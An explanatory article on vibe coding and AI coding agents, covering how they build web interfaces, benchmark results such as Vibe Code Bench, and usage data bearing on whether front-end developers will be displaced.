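# Vibe coding and the displacement of front-end and interface developers by AI coding tools

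## What vibe coding is and what front-end developers do

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person tells an AI tool what they want, runs the result, and judges it by how it behaves, reading little or none of the code. Front-end developers write the part of a website or app that users see and operate, mostly in HTML (what is on the page), CSS (how it looks) and JavaScript or its stricter variant TypeScript (what happens when somebody clicks). Because websites and user interfaces were among the first things people made by vibe coding, many people expect AI coding tools to affect front-end developers before other programmers. Testing that expectation requires clear definitions, because the meaning of "vibe coding" has changed a good deal since 2025 and official statistics do not count front-end developers.

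### How the phrase began and spread

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, coined the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the full text onto his blog a few days later. Karpathy described talking aloud to Composer, the AI feature of a code editor called Cursor. He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. When the tool could not fix a bug, he asked for random changes until the bug went away. The point was to "forget that the code even exists". He thought the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". In one example, he asked the tool to "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half" because he was too lazy to find the right line himself. Padding is the blank space around the contents of a box on the screen, and adjusting it is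 one of the smallest front-end tasks.

Claims about vibe coding soon became less modest. In March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described it as a way for people who cannot code to make apps and websites. That month the start-up accelerator Y Combinator said that a quarter of the companies answering its survey had codebases more than 95% written by AI. TechTarget reported the figure alongside a revived prediction that developer jobs would soon be obsolete. The figure does not show how many of the companies were vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, because people may still have read every line of the code.

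In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), Willison reserved the term "vibe coding" for "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it and can explain it to someone else, Willison considered the work ordinary software development, even if an LLM wrote the code.

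He more or less lost that argument. Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025, and the Irish Examiner's *Word that describes using AI to write computer code* describes it as software development that turns natural language into code with AI, with no mention of leaving the code unread. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also uses the phrase broadly. It includes styles of work built around written plans and automated tests, which are much more careful than pasting in error messages and hoping for a fix. By February 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani was calling it a "suitcase term" in *Agentic Engineering* (2026) because people used it for anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined professional workflow.

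Karpathy proposed a second name that week, "agentic engineering", for what professionals now do, which is to direct AI agents and oversee their output while "you are not writing the code directly 99% of the time" (post reprinted by the blog gu-log in *Vibe Coding Turns One*, 2026). In *Vibe Coding* (2026), Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, prefers "agentic programming" but makes the same distinction from vibe coding. He says these programmers may never type code again but still care what is in it.

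In practice, vibe coding is messier than either definition. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, watched about eight and a half hours of video of programmers who used the phrase for their own work. These programmers scanned the generated code quickly, tried out the application, and sometimes stopped to edit by hand, which suggests that even enthusiasts looked at the code. One of them wanted an animated diagram, an almost purely visual job that he or she felt unable to do unaided, and settled for getting "80% of the way". The study covers only five videos from spring 2025, none of which shows a person without programming experience, so it does not show how a shop owner would do.

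In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for software other people depend on. He compares this to relying on another team's service inside a large company, where you read the documentation, use the service, and look at the code only when something goes wrong. The comparison bothers him because an AI tool, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose and can't answer for its mistakes.

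The narrow meaning is still the useful one for thinking about jobs, because the loose usage hides the difference between two threats to developers. If a restaurant owner can get a working site without anybody reading the code, the owner may not need a developer at all. If a developer directs agents and checks the results, the developer stays, but it is unclear how many such developers a company wants. In a mid-2025 survey reported in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), nearly 72% of developers said that vibe coding, which the question defined as generating entire applications from prompts, was not part of their professional work.

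### Assistants, agents and app builders

A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a developer writes. In the early GitHub Copilot, the standard example, the developer types a comment or the first line of a function, a suggested block appears in faint text, and the developer accepts, changes or ignores it. Asking ChatGPT for a snippet and pasting it in works much the same way. Meske, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development*, treat these tools as the stage just before vibe coding, because they produce separate pieces of code that the developer still has to check and fit into the program.

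A coding agent also does the fitting. It plans, edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, and the developer may look only at the end result. Anthropic's Claude Code came out in the same month as Karpathy's post, and Willison, looking back on 2025, called its quiet release the most impactful event of the year. But Karpathy wrote in February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". It therefore matters whether a study of AI and programmers uses data from before or after December 2025.

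In Stack Overflow's large annual survey in 2025, 14% of respondents used AI agents daily at work. By April 2026 the share rose to 37%, and 40% among developers, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). The 2026 figures come from a separate "pulse" survey, so some of the increase may reflect who answered.

An app builder, such as Lovable, Replit or Bolt, is a web service that turns a plain-language request into a hosted application, which runs on the service's computers and has a web address. The customer describes the site, looks at a preview and asks for changes. App builders usually use a coding agent, and differ from one mainly in being made for people who don't want to see code. Claude Artifacts was one of the earliest tools of this general type. When Willison described it in March 2025, it ran its creations in a locked-down window that could not contact other sites.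 This made it very safe for beginners, but it also meant that a booking form made there could not send bookings anywhere.

The idea of letting customers skip the developer predates AI coding tools. Meske and colleagues trace it to platforms such as WordPress and Shopify, where people without programming skills have long built sites by choosing templates and filling in settings. A template only helps if somebody has already made one that fits, and app builders relax that limit. The boundaries between types of tool also change. Copilot, which began as an assistant, gained an agent in 2025.

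### One booking form

A restaurant might want a page where customers can book a table. The page needs fields for the date, time, number of people, name and phone number, and a button. Few useful pages are simpler, but building it involves most of what a front-end developer does.

The work usually starts from a design, which consists of pictures of the page at phone and desktop widths. The developer breaks the design into components, the reusable pieces of an interface, such as text fields, date pickers, menus and buttons. The restaurant's gift-voucher page can then use the same button without anybody writing it again. Components have more states than the pictures show. The designer may have drawn only the button's ordinary state, but it must also look right while it waits for a reply and when the form is incomplete.

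The developer styles the interface at the same time, using CSS to set fonts, colours and spacing. The developer also writes CSS rules for how the layout changes as the screen narrows, so that the date and time sit side by side on a laptop and stack on a phone. Karpathy's sidebar request was for a styling change.

The developer also has to handle what customers type into the form. A customer might pick a date that has passed, enter a party of 40, or type a phone number with brackets and a country code. The developer decides what to reject, whether to show an error during typing or only after the customer presses the button, and where the message appears. One bad entry must not erase the others.

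The page sends a valid booking to the back-end, the part of the system that users do not see, such as servers, databases and business rules. The back-end checks for a free table, stores the booking and replies. If the booking succeeds, the page shows a confirmation. The page also has to show a suitable message when another customer has just taken the last table or when no reply comes. It must also prevent a customer from booking twice by pressing the button twice. The back-end repeats the checks on date and party size, because anyone with a little skill can send it a request without going through the page.

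Developers finish by testing the page in several browsers and on screens ranging from small phones to wide monitors. Some customers cannot use a mouse and move through the form with the keyboard. Blind customers may use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, so the code must link the word "Date" to its field. If the code only places the word next to the field, the page looks correct, but the screen reader may announce a field with no name. Vibe coders judge code by its results, so they catch some faults more easily than others. They can see a wrong colour at once but may never notice a missing label, and double bookings may not appear until a busy day.

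### Who does this work, and how the United States counts them

A full-stack developer works on both the front-end and the back-end, so one person can build a whole site for a small business such as a restaurant. On a larger project, an interface designer decides how the booking form looks and how customers move through it, a front-end developer builds it, and a back-end developer builds the system that handles the bookings.

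Design and development jobs overlap more than their titles suggest. O*NET's *Web and Digital Interface Designers*, an entry in an official US database of occupations, lists user research and prototyping among designers' tasks, but also writing supporting code, planning for legal accessibility requirements, and testing on all browser and device types. Either a designer or a developer could do much of the work on the booking form.

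US statistics have no category for front-end developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers* mentions them as one specialism among web developers, next to back-end developers and the webmasters who keep sites running, and gives no separate number for any of them. It counts two occupations:

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Self-employed |
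|---|---|---|---|
| Web developers | 87,400 | $92,650 | 18% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 132,700 | $104,000 | 13% |

Neither row is a count of front-end developers. The first includes back-end specialists. The second, which is larger and better paid, is mostly people with "designer" in their title. Someone who builds a banking app's interface may instead be counted as a software developer, a category with much higher pay (median $134,040, including software testers). The pay figures also leave out the self-employed, who number roughly 15,700 web developers and 17,300 designers by the Bureau's percentages. They include the freelancers who build sites for small businesses, who are probably the most exposed to clients who can use an app builder instead.

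### Exposure, displacement and the jobs nobody advertises

Exposure here means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a front-end developer's job consisted of ten equal tasks and AI could do or speed up six of them, its exposure would be 60%. Exposure measures what the tools can do, not whether employers have bought them or would respond by cutting staff or by ordering more websites.

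Displacement is a fall in demand for a group of workers because AI does their tasks. It can happen through layoffs, fewer hires or lost contracts. High exposure makes displacement possible but not certain.

Economists also distinguish automation, where AI performs a task for the user, from augmentation, where AI works with the user on it. A developer who tells an agent to build a booking form and accepts the result has automated the task. A developer who asks why the date picker fails in Safari, tries a suggestion, and then challenges the tool's answer is using AI to augment the work. Augmentation is not necessarily better for workers than automation. If AI lets a developer work twice as fast and there is no extra work to do, the employer may need only one developer where it had two.

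Layoffs are the visible form of displacement, but more of it may well come from employers not replacing people who leave. The Bureau projects slow growth in both web occupations to 2035, and its projections imply about 13,600 openings a year across the two. Only about 1,100 of those come from growth. The other 12,500 or so come from people retiring or moving to other kinds of work. If employers filled none of those 12,500, the two occupations together would shrink by 5% to 6% in a year without any layoffs. The actual decline would be smaller, partly because people keep their jobs when there are few others to move to.

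That kind of contraction mainly hurts people trying to enter the field, such as graduates looking for a first job. It is also hard to see in the data, because employers leave no record when they decide not to advertise a job. The same is true of lost freelance work. If the restaurant owner makes the booking form in an app builder, the web developer who would have been hired never hears about it.

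## How AI tools turn a request into a working interface

A restaurant owner who types "make a page where my customers can book a table" into an app builder leaves nearly everything undecided, including the opening days, the maximum party size and where the bookings go. The agent guesses the missing details, writes the page, runs it and corrects the faults it can detect. The owner then looks at the result and asks for changes, and the agent repeats the process. This loop suits interfaces unusually well, though each of the reasons has exceptions.

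### From a sentence to a published page

Many tools can begin with a plan. According to Lovable's *Brainstorm in Plan mode*, the user can edit the plan, and the code changes only after the user approves it. Replit's *Plan mode* advises users to state their goal, what to include now and what can wait, what must not change, which approaches to compare, and how they will check the result. For the booking form, a good answer might be that customers should be able to book without phoning, deposits can wait, the menu page must not change, and the check is to try booking the last table from two phones at once. Most restaurant owners would not think of that check, though a developer probably would.

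The person can also supply a picture. A screenshot of another restaurant's booking page shows its layout and colours but not what happens after a click. A design file from Figma, an interface design tool, is more exact. Anthropic describes Claude Code building an interface from a Figma mock-up and then opening the page in a browser to check that it matches.

Next the agent chooses a framework, a ready-made structure for an application, and often a library of prewritten components. The owner normally specifies neither and gets the tool's defaults, whereas a company developer would name the framework and components the company already uses. When nobody specifies them, the choices vary a good deal. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) had to prescribe one set of tools for every application that models built in their *Vibe Code Bench* test, because the results were otherwise too different to compare.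 They chose React (a framework that builds pages from components), Tailwind (ready-made styles) and Supabase (a database service that also handles log-ins).

AI coding tools may leave out the back-end by default. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) found that the agents it tested tended to produce only front-end pages, so the prompts had to explicitly request a back-end and a database. Without these, a booking form would look finished but would not save any bookings.

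The agent then writes the code for the page, its components and its styles. If there is a back-end, it also writes code to store bookings and refuse a party of 40. The owner can wait or queue more requests. App builders save beginners a lot of work at this stage by setting up the database and hosting. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for medical staff on making their own software, recommends app builders to beginners for that reason and warns that coding agents work best for people with some engineering knowledge.

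The first errors appear when the application starts, many of them as text that the agent can read and act on. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard for the test by Tran and colleagues, reports that most models got the commands for installing extra software wrong on the first attempt. The best recovered by the second or third, while the worst wasted a large part of their time. Weaker models also had trouble connecting the page to its database because they supplied the database's address only when the page ran, but the front-end needs it when the agent builds the page.

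A page can start without errors and still be wrong, so the tools also inspect it. Anthropic's *Preview, review, and merge with Claude Code* describes an agent that runs the page on the developer's own computer, views it, reads the browser's error log and keeps revising. Lovable's *Browser testing* describes an agent that uses a remote browser to click buttons, fill in and submit forms, and take screenshots at different screen sizes. The agent could enter a past date in the booking form, for example, to see whether an error message appears. But Lovable says that most of its checking tools run only when the user asks, so the owner has to request testing and preferably suggest some awkward cases to try.

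Revision draws on several kinds of feedback, which Ge and colleagues sort into messages from the software that checks code, results of running the program, human comments, and the model's criticism of its own work. The owner provides the human comments, and being able to point at parts of the interface has made this easier. In Claude Code, for example, a user can select the date field in the preview and attach a comment to it instead of explaining which box needs to be bigger.

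An app builder also publishes the interface once the owner approves it. The owner may add a domain name, and supplies an email account if the form will send confirmations. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that only 984 of 8,695 vibe-coded web applications, or 11%, were actively deployed. Some of the others were presumably experiments that nobody meant to publish.

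### Why interfaces suit the loop, and where they do not

Anyone can see that a button has slid off the screen, even if they can't read code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, write that a graphical interface can take a person a long time to make but can be easy to judge. People who have an AI tool make the interface and judge the result themselves can therefore save time. They save less with payroll software, because checking a tax calculation can take as long as doing it.

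Their own experiment suggests that judging by eye still takes some skill. They showed 100 students sample applications, let them prompt an agent and refine the results without seeing code, and had a human grade the final versions. Students with higher scores on a computer science test did better (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). The computer science result held after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. Those test scores account for only about 15% of the variation between students, so a computer science degree is hardly a requirement, but knowing how software works does seem to help people describe what they want or notice what is missing.

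The faults hardest to catch by eye are those in state, the information an application keeps between actions, such as which tables customers have already booked. For *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four applications through four rounds of scripted requests. They compared every version with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, in which the application typically ran and looked plausible but did the wrong thing. Lovable's scheduler for workshop speakers lost the whole schedule when the user reloaded the page. All three image galleries saved a user's favourites by position instead of by picture, so after a reload the favourites were different pictures. When a later request allowed several speakers per slot, all three systems also dropped the rule that a speaker could fill only one slot.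 A restaurant's booking application might lose its limit on bookings per table in the same way when the owner asks for a second evening sitting.

A user could find most of these faults by reloading the page or retrying an old rule, but only if they thought to do so. Asking an AI model to look for them helps, but it can miss some. When Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four applications, the best model found 26. Their own tool, which lets a user point at parts of the interface and state which should affect which, found all 30. The test favoured their tool, which can fully express only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally. The researchers also told the models to avoid frameworks, which may have made lost state more common than in ordinary use.

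Agents also benefit because models learn from existing code, and the web is full of similar sign-up pages, menus and date pickers. Component libraries provide the harder components ready-made, so the agent doesn't have to write them. These advantages may partly explain why about 96% of the applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* were web applications, although people also want websites.

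This stock of examples helps less with unusual interactions. In *WebGameBench* (2026), researchers had 12 agents build browser games from 111 written specifications, then tested the controls, rules and restart button in a real browser. The best set-up produced a usable game 76.9% of the time and an excellent one 20.2% of the time. Vir and colleagues saw smaller versions of the problem in a shopping app whose cards looked like a dating app's but did nothing when swiped, and in two task boards whose archive area ignored any card dropped there. For the restaurant, a floor plan on which customers drag their party to the window table is a much riskier request than an ordinary date picker.

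Many interface errors are also easy to fix. If the booking button is the wrong green, the owner can correct it with one more message before any customer sees it. But the same form can contain more serious errors, such as allowing double bookings, which nobody will find just by looking at the preview.

Small errors can also do more damage in an existing company codebase. A bank's form for branch appointments might share its button with hundreds of other pages, so an agent that changes the button to fix one page could break the others. The agent also has to find and use the bank's own date picker, which appears in no public examples. There is little direct evidence of how well agents work in such codebases. The closest comes from *ViBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models failed completely much more often when they had to extend applications that AI had already built. A ten-year-old company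 system might be better organised than those applications or much worse, so the result may not apply to it.

### Vibe Code Bench

Vibe Code Bench tests the whole process, from request to working application. The model receives a plain-language description, under a page long, of an application such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation site or a tool for approving purchases. It has up to 5 hours or 1,000 turns to build the application, using a browser, a command line, and test versions of database, payment and email services. Nobody answers questions or comments on drafts. A separate AI agent then clicks through the finished application, following written tests such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out.

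A test passes when at least 90% of its steps succeed. The tests that produce the published scores average about 11 steps, so a typical test can pass with one failed step but not two. All steps count equally, so the one allowed failure could be a missing heading or a missing confirmation. An application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 applications.

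Scores rose sharply within a year. The table shows selected entries from the leaderboard Vals AI published on 11 November 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best result in the early 2026 study by Tran and colleagues.

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.77% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.91% | $8.11 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.59% | $38.51 | 39 minutes |
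| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 87.73% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 83.70% | $0.05 | 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.77% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 14.30% | $6.42 | 173 minutes |

Lower prices may matter as much as higher scores. Vals AI spends $10 to $20 testing each application, which is at least 200 times the cost of building one with Muse Ember.

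No model consistently delivers applications that pass every test, and even the leader does badly on a few, so a score of 93.77% does not mean that 94 applications in 100 are flawless. Small gaps between the leading scores in the early-2026 study mean little, since each score had a standard error of more than four points. The grading is also imperfect. The AI grader agreed with human reviewers on 86.4% of individual steps, while pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other on 89% to 94%.

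Tran and colleagues also found that, across 16 models, those that used the browser more often while building scored higher (a correlation of 0.72), while the number of edits had almost no relation to the score (0.09). GPT-5.2 used the browser nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2-Codex and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9%. Better models may be better at testing along with everything else, so the correlation does not prove that inspecting the page raised the score, although the loop is a reason to expect that it did.

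Among failed tests in applications that at least started, only 6% were due to display and navigation faults. Missing features accounted for 46.7%, problems with sign-up, log-in or user roles for 20.4%, and rules that blocked a legitimate action for 14.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on applications that used no outside services and 30% on those that needed both email and payments, as a booking form that takes deposits and sends confirmations would. The newest models must have closed much of that gap to score above 90% overall, but these results suggest that the models built the visible interface better than the parts behind it.

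Tran and colleagues' benchmark leaves out much of what front-end developers do, including visual design, security and the readability of the code. Every application used the same set of tools and began from an empty folder, so the scores are a poor guide to work on an existing site. Human reviewers also made sure that each tested feature appeared in the description or clearly followed from it, but nobody checks the restaurant owner's request this way. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on organisations that make software instead of buying it, caution that the scores measure tested functions and not complete applications.

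### Appearance and editing

Other benchmarks cover narrower parts of the work. According to *VISTA* (2026), some researchers give a model a screenshot to reproduce, others give it written requirements and test the functions, and a few include the back-end and database. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) warns that using the rendered page as the main evidence makes testing easy to scale but biases the field towards correct appearance. Arena (2026) collects people's votes on front-end work by different models. By 19 June 2026 it had 391,241 votes on 90 models, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead among the models it highlighted. Because the votes only rank models against one another, the leading model might still be mediocre.

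Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, tried to measure visual quality on a fixed scale. Professional designers rated 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including colour, typography and layout. Twelve models then received a written description of each page, with its text and images but no picture of the original. An AI judge, calibrated to the designers' ratings, scored the results. The seven strongest models scored between 2.78 and 3.18. Kimi-K3 scored highest and won almost 80% of its head-to-head comparisons, but its score was still near the middle of the designers' scale. Scores did not consistently improve when the same seven models ran inside Claude Code, where they could revise their work.

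Some of this bunching around 3 may come from the scoring method. If the judge's marks match the designers' only loosely, adjusting them pulls high and low marks towards the average and hides real differences. Newer models may also design better. But how well an interface works is clearly separate from how good it looks, since two of the seven models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, score 88.40% and 80.50% on Vibe Code Bench.

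An agent that revises its own page also has to notice what is wrong with it. To test this, Deng and colleagues damaged pages in controlled ways, such as by disturbing the spacing or typography, and showed models the original next to the damaged version. The best model picked out the damaged page about 91% of the time, but it correctly identified the page, the kinds of fault and their exact locations in only 24.7% of 660 cases. When it also had the pages' code, it repaired 75.6% of them.

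Some models may make little use of screenshots when they repair pages. Removing the screenshots lowered Kimi-K3's repair rate only from 57.3% to 53.8%, which suggests that it worked mostly from the code and its own earlier diagnosis. Removing them lowered Qwen3.8-Max's rate much more, from 54.7% to 25.3%. Even an agent that takes a screenshot of the booking form may therefore miss uneven spacing that a designer would spot.

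### Outdated code

The large stock of old examples that AI tools learn from also leads them to write outdated code. In a November 2026 talk, *Why Your Coding Agent Still Writes 2019 Web Code*, Rick Viscomi of Google's Chrome team argued that leading agents routinely ship hundreds of lines of old-style JavaScript for things that browsers can now do with built-in HTML and CSS features. freeCodeCamp's *How to Stop Your AI Coding Agent from Writing Outdated Code* gives the example of a tooltip, a small box of explanation that appears beside an item on the page. The agent's version looked polished and had the right label for screen readers, but it came with a layer of JavaScript to hide the box, handle touch and detect clicks elsewhere. Current browsers have built-in features for much of this.

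The likely cause is that models learned from many years of pages written before the newer features existed. Google Chrome's *Get started with Modern Web Guidance* adds that models may have wrong information about recent features and may ignore which browsers a project has to support. On the booking form, for example, the owner may want a red border around an invalid phone number, but only after the customer has had a chance to type it. Developers once needed a script for this. CSS can now do it with the `:user-invalid` selector, but an agent may still write the script.

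A person cannot catch this by eye, because the old and new versions can look and behave the same. The old version leaves more code for the customer's phone to download and for somebody to maintain, but it is sometimes the right choice, for instance when many customers use old browsers that lack the new feature.

Google's remedy is a set of instructions that coding agents can consult for more than 100 common web tasks. In the company's early tests, agents followed modern practice 37 percentage points more often with the instructions than without them. A little guidance therefore changed the code a great deal, but Google wrote both the instructions and the tests, and the tests checked whether agents followed the recommended methods, not whether users got better pages. A developer can also add one line to the project's instruction file stating which generation of browser features the agent may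 use, though the restaurant owner is unlikely to know about this option.

The same habit appears outside the browser. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project, tested how often models used the framework's built-in functions. The rate ranged from 8% for a DeepSeek model to 35% for Claude Fable, which still wrote its own version in most runs where a built-in function was available. Runs that used the built-in function solved the task 92% of the time, compared with 87% for runs that used a home-made version. Because the home-made code usually worked, someone who judges only by results would seldom have a reason to look for it.

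## Which software tasks are handed to AI first

Benchmarks such as Vibe Code Bench measure what AI tools can build. Researchers who want to know what people ask the tools to build mostly depend on the companies that sell them, which hold the records. Anthropic has published several rounds of figures since early 2025, and OpenAI and JetBrains, a maker of code editors, followed in 2026. The early figures suggested heavy use for front-end work. The later ones cover far more activity but mostly do not separate front-end work from the rest.

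### April 2025: mostly web languages

Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025, a few weeks after Claude Code came out. Half came from Claude Code and half from the chatbot Claude.ai. An AI tool sorted the conversations by topic, such as "UI/UX component development", and by how the person and Claude divided the work, so researchers saw only totals. Because Anthropic gave the two products equal weight, the percentages for topics and languages don't reflect how much people used each product.

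Automation accounted for 79% of conversations on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai. Anthropic counted two patterns as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user sets a task and says little more (43.8% on Claude Code, 27.5% on Claude.ai). In a "feedback loop", Claude does the work while the user reports back on the results (35.8% and 21.3%). Karpathy's habit of pasting in error messages without comment would count as a feedback loop, but so would a careful developer's practice of testing every change and describing each fault exactly. The 79% therefore reflects how often Claude did the task and is a poor guide to how closely users checked its work.

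JavaScript and TypeScript together made up 31% of queries, and HTML and CSS another 28%. Python, used for both back-end work and data analysis, made up 14%. Two of the five most common tasks were also user-facing, with interface components at 12% of conversations and web and mobile apps at 8%. Anthropic speculated that jobs centred on simple applications and interfaces might face disruption sooner than purely back-end jobs, and that these developers might move towards higher-level design.

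The language figures support that idea less than they seem to. JavaScript also runs on servers, so some of the 31% was back-end work. Anthropic thought the HTML share was slightly inflated because Claude Artifacts uses HTML for much of its output. Students, academics, hobbyists and people following tutorials accounted for about half of the interactions, and Anthropic left out its Team and Enterprise plans, where more of the company work would be. Web languages were also among the most widely used long before these tools existed. The 59% share shows a tilt towards web work only if web work is well under 59% of all programming, which Anthropic did not measure.

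### August 2025 to April 2026: less fixing, more operating

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, matched Claude.ai conversations on every subject to task descriptions in O*NET. Between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, creating code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, and designing, building or maintaining websites rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. Debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, and they suggested that more reliable models had left people with less to fix. The line between creating and debugging is blurred, because about three quarters of the rise in creating came from a single O*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which includes changes to old code.

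They also sampled a million transcripts from Anthropic's API, which companies and developers use to build Claude into their own software. The April study had excluded this traffic. Developing and debugging the front-end code of web applications made up 6.0% of it, second to general technical troubleshooting at 6.1%. Designing interface elements added 1.8%. About 77% of the transcripts showed automation. Front-end work was very roughly a sixth of the computer and mathematical tasks, which made up about 44% of API traffic. That share is not far from the 20% for interfaces and apps in April, but the comparison is loose because the two studies sorted tasks differently.

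A task's share of use within one product can also change because people switch products. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's figures for February 2026, coding was still the top use, at 35%, but was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. Some of the debugging that disappeared from Claude.ai in 2025 may have moved to Claude Code.

The largest later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), avoids part of this problem by looking only at Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes December 2025, when Karpathy thinks agents began to work. A model read each transcript and assigned the whole session to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic then compared these labels with automatic logs of whether any lines of code had changed. More than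 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed changes. This check can catch sessions wrongly labelled as coding, but it can't show whether a session was spent building or fixing.

Over the whole period, 25% of sessions went to writing new code, 26% to fixing it, and 5% to testing it or directing other agents. Operating software, which means deploying, configuring and monitoring it, took 17%. Another 14% went to planning or exploring, and 13% to data analysis or prose. The mix changed quickly:

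| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |
| Everything else, including building new software | about 43% | about 40% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. It suggests that building new software kept roughly the same share while repair's share shrank. Better models may have made fewer mistakes, and agents may have fixed more of their own mistakes during sessions counted as building. Newer users may also have brought different work.

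Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On the booking form, the owner would decide that parties larger than eight must phone, and Claude would decide how the page enforces that rule. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions after each one.

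Anthropic's figures on success matter most to the question of whether customers will still need a developer. A model inferred each person's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and was told not to treat coding itself as a sign of a programming job. It could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified" success if the transcript showed that the person got what they wanted and contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project or the person's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached this standard 34% of the time and everybody else 29%. The figures for at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

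Knowledge of the problem made more difference than occupation. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the model rated the user a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when it rated the user intermediate or better. Under this rating, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce is an expert. A restaurant owner who can state how long a party of six keeps its table would probably be rated highly too.

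The small gap between programmers and others may understate the real difference. Non-programmers who use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues, and they may attempt easier tasks. Someone who cannot read code may also confirm that a booking form works without testing what happens when two customers request the same table. Anthropic could not see what happened to the code after the session.

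The larger study can't test the speculation about interface jobs from a year earlier, because none of its nine kinds of work is front-end development. A date picker and a payroll service both count as "building". In a separate report that month, Anthropic (2026) came closer to testing it by rating, from 1 to 5, how many decisions people left to Claude for each type of output. Apps and websites were among the highest, along with games and presentations, while translations and calculations were among the lowest. Claude Code scored above the chat products for 26 of 31 types of output. The owner's one-line request for a booking page would probably rate high, since it leaves nearly everything open. The rating measures how much of a website people leave to Claude once they ask for one, not how many websites they would otherwise have paid a developer to build.

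### Figures from OpenAI and JetBrains

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model labelled each request by the result the user wanted, and one label covered front-end interfaces (new or changed screens, components, layouts and navigation). The paper names questions about existing code, configuring environments, documentation, managing code repositories and bug fixing as common tasks, but not front-end interfaces. The list is not a ranking, so this omission is weak evidence that front-end requests are less common. Measured in tokens, the small units of text that models produce, engineering operations took the largest share at most levels of seniority in client organisations, which fits the rise in operating work on Claude Code.

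They also assigned each user a role based on the kind of request the user made most often over 30 days. Front-end engineers were 4% of users in organisations and 5% of individual users. Back-end engineers were 10% and 5%, and full-stack engineers 18% and 21%. Because the labels come from requests and not from job titles, a front-end developer who now has Codex write the server code as well may appear as full-stack. The figures therefore don't establish that front-end developers use Codex less than others.

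People also gave Codex larger tasks over time. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who made an eight-hour request rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These times are rough because a model estimated them. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work, which suggests that people hand over a large piece of work and then ask for small corrections.

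Some of the growth came from outside the profession. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of individual non-developer Codex users grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, though from a small base. Inside OpenAI, more than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. These employees have unlimited use of the tool and many expert colleagues, so few other companies would match them yet.

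The newest figures come from JetBrains. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, sorted about 14,000 messages from 4,782 agent sessions into 16 types. Bug fixes were the most common at 25.9%, followed by new features at 18.9%. In sessions with at least three messages, general programming questions made up 9.7% and requests to explain the project's own code 6.1%. Three models given the same messages agreed on only 76.1% of labels on average, so small differences between categories are not very reliable.

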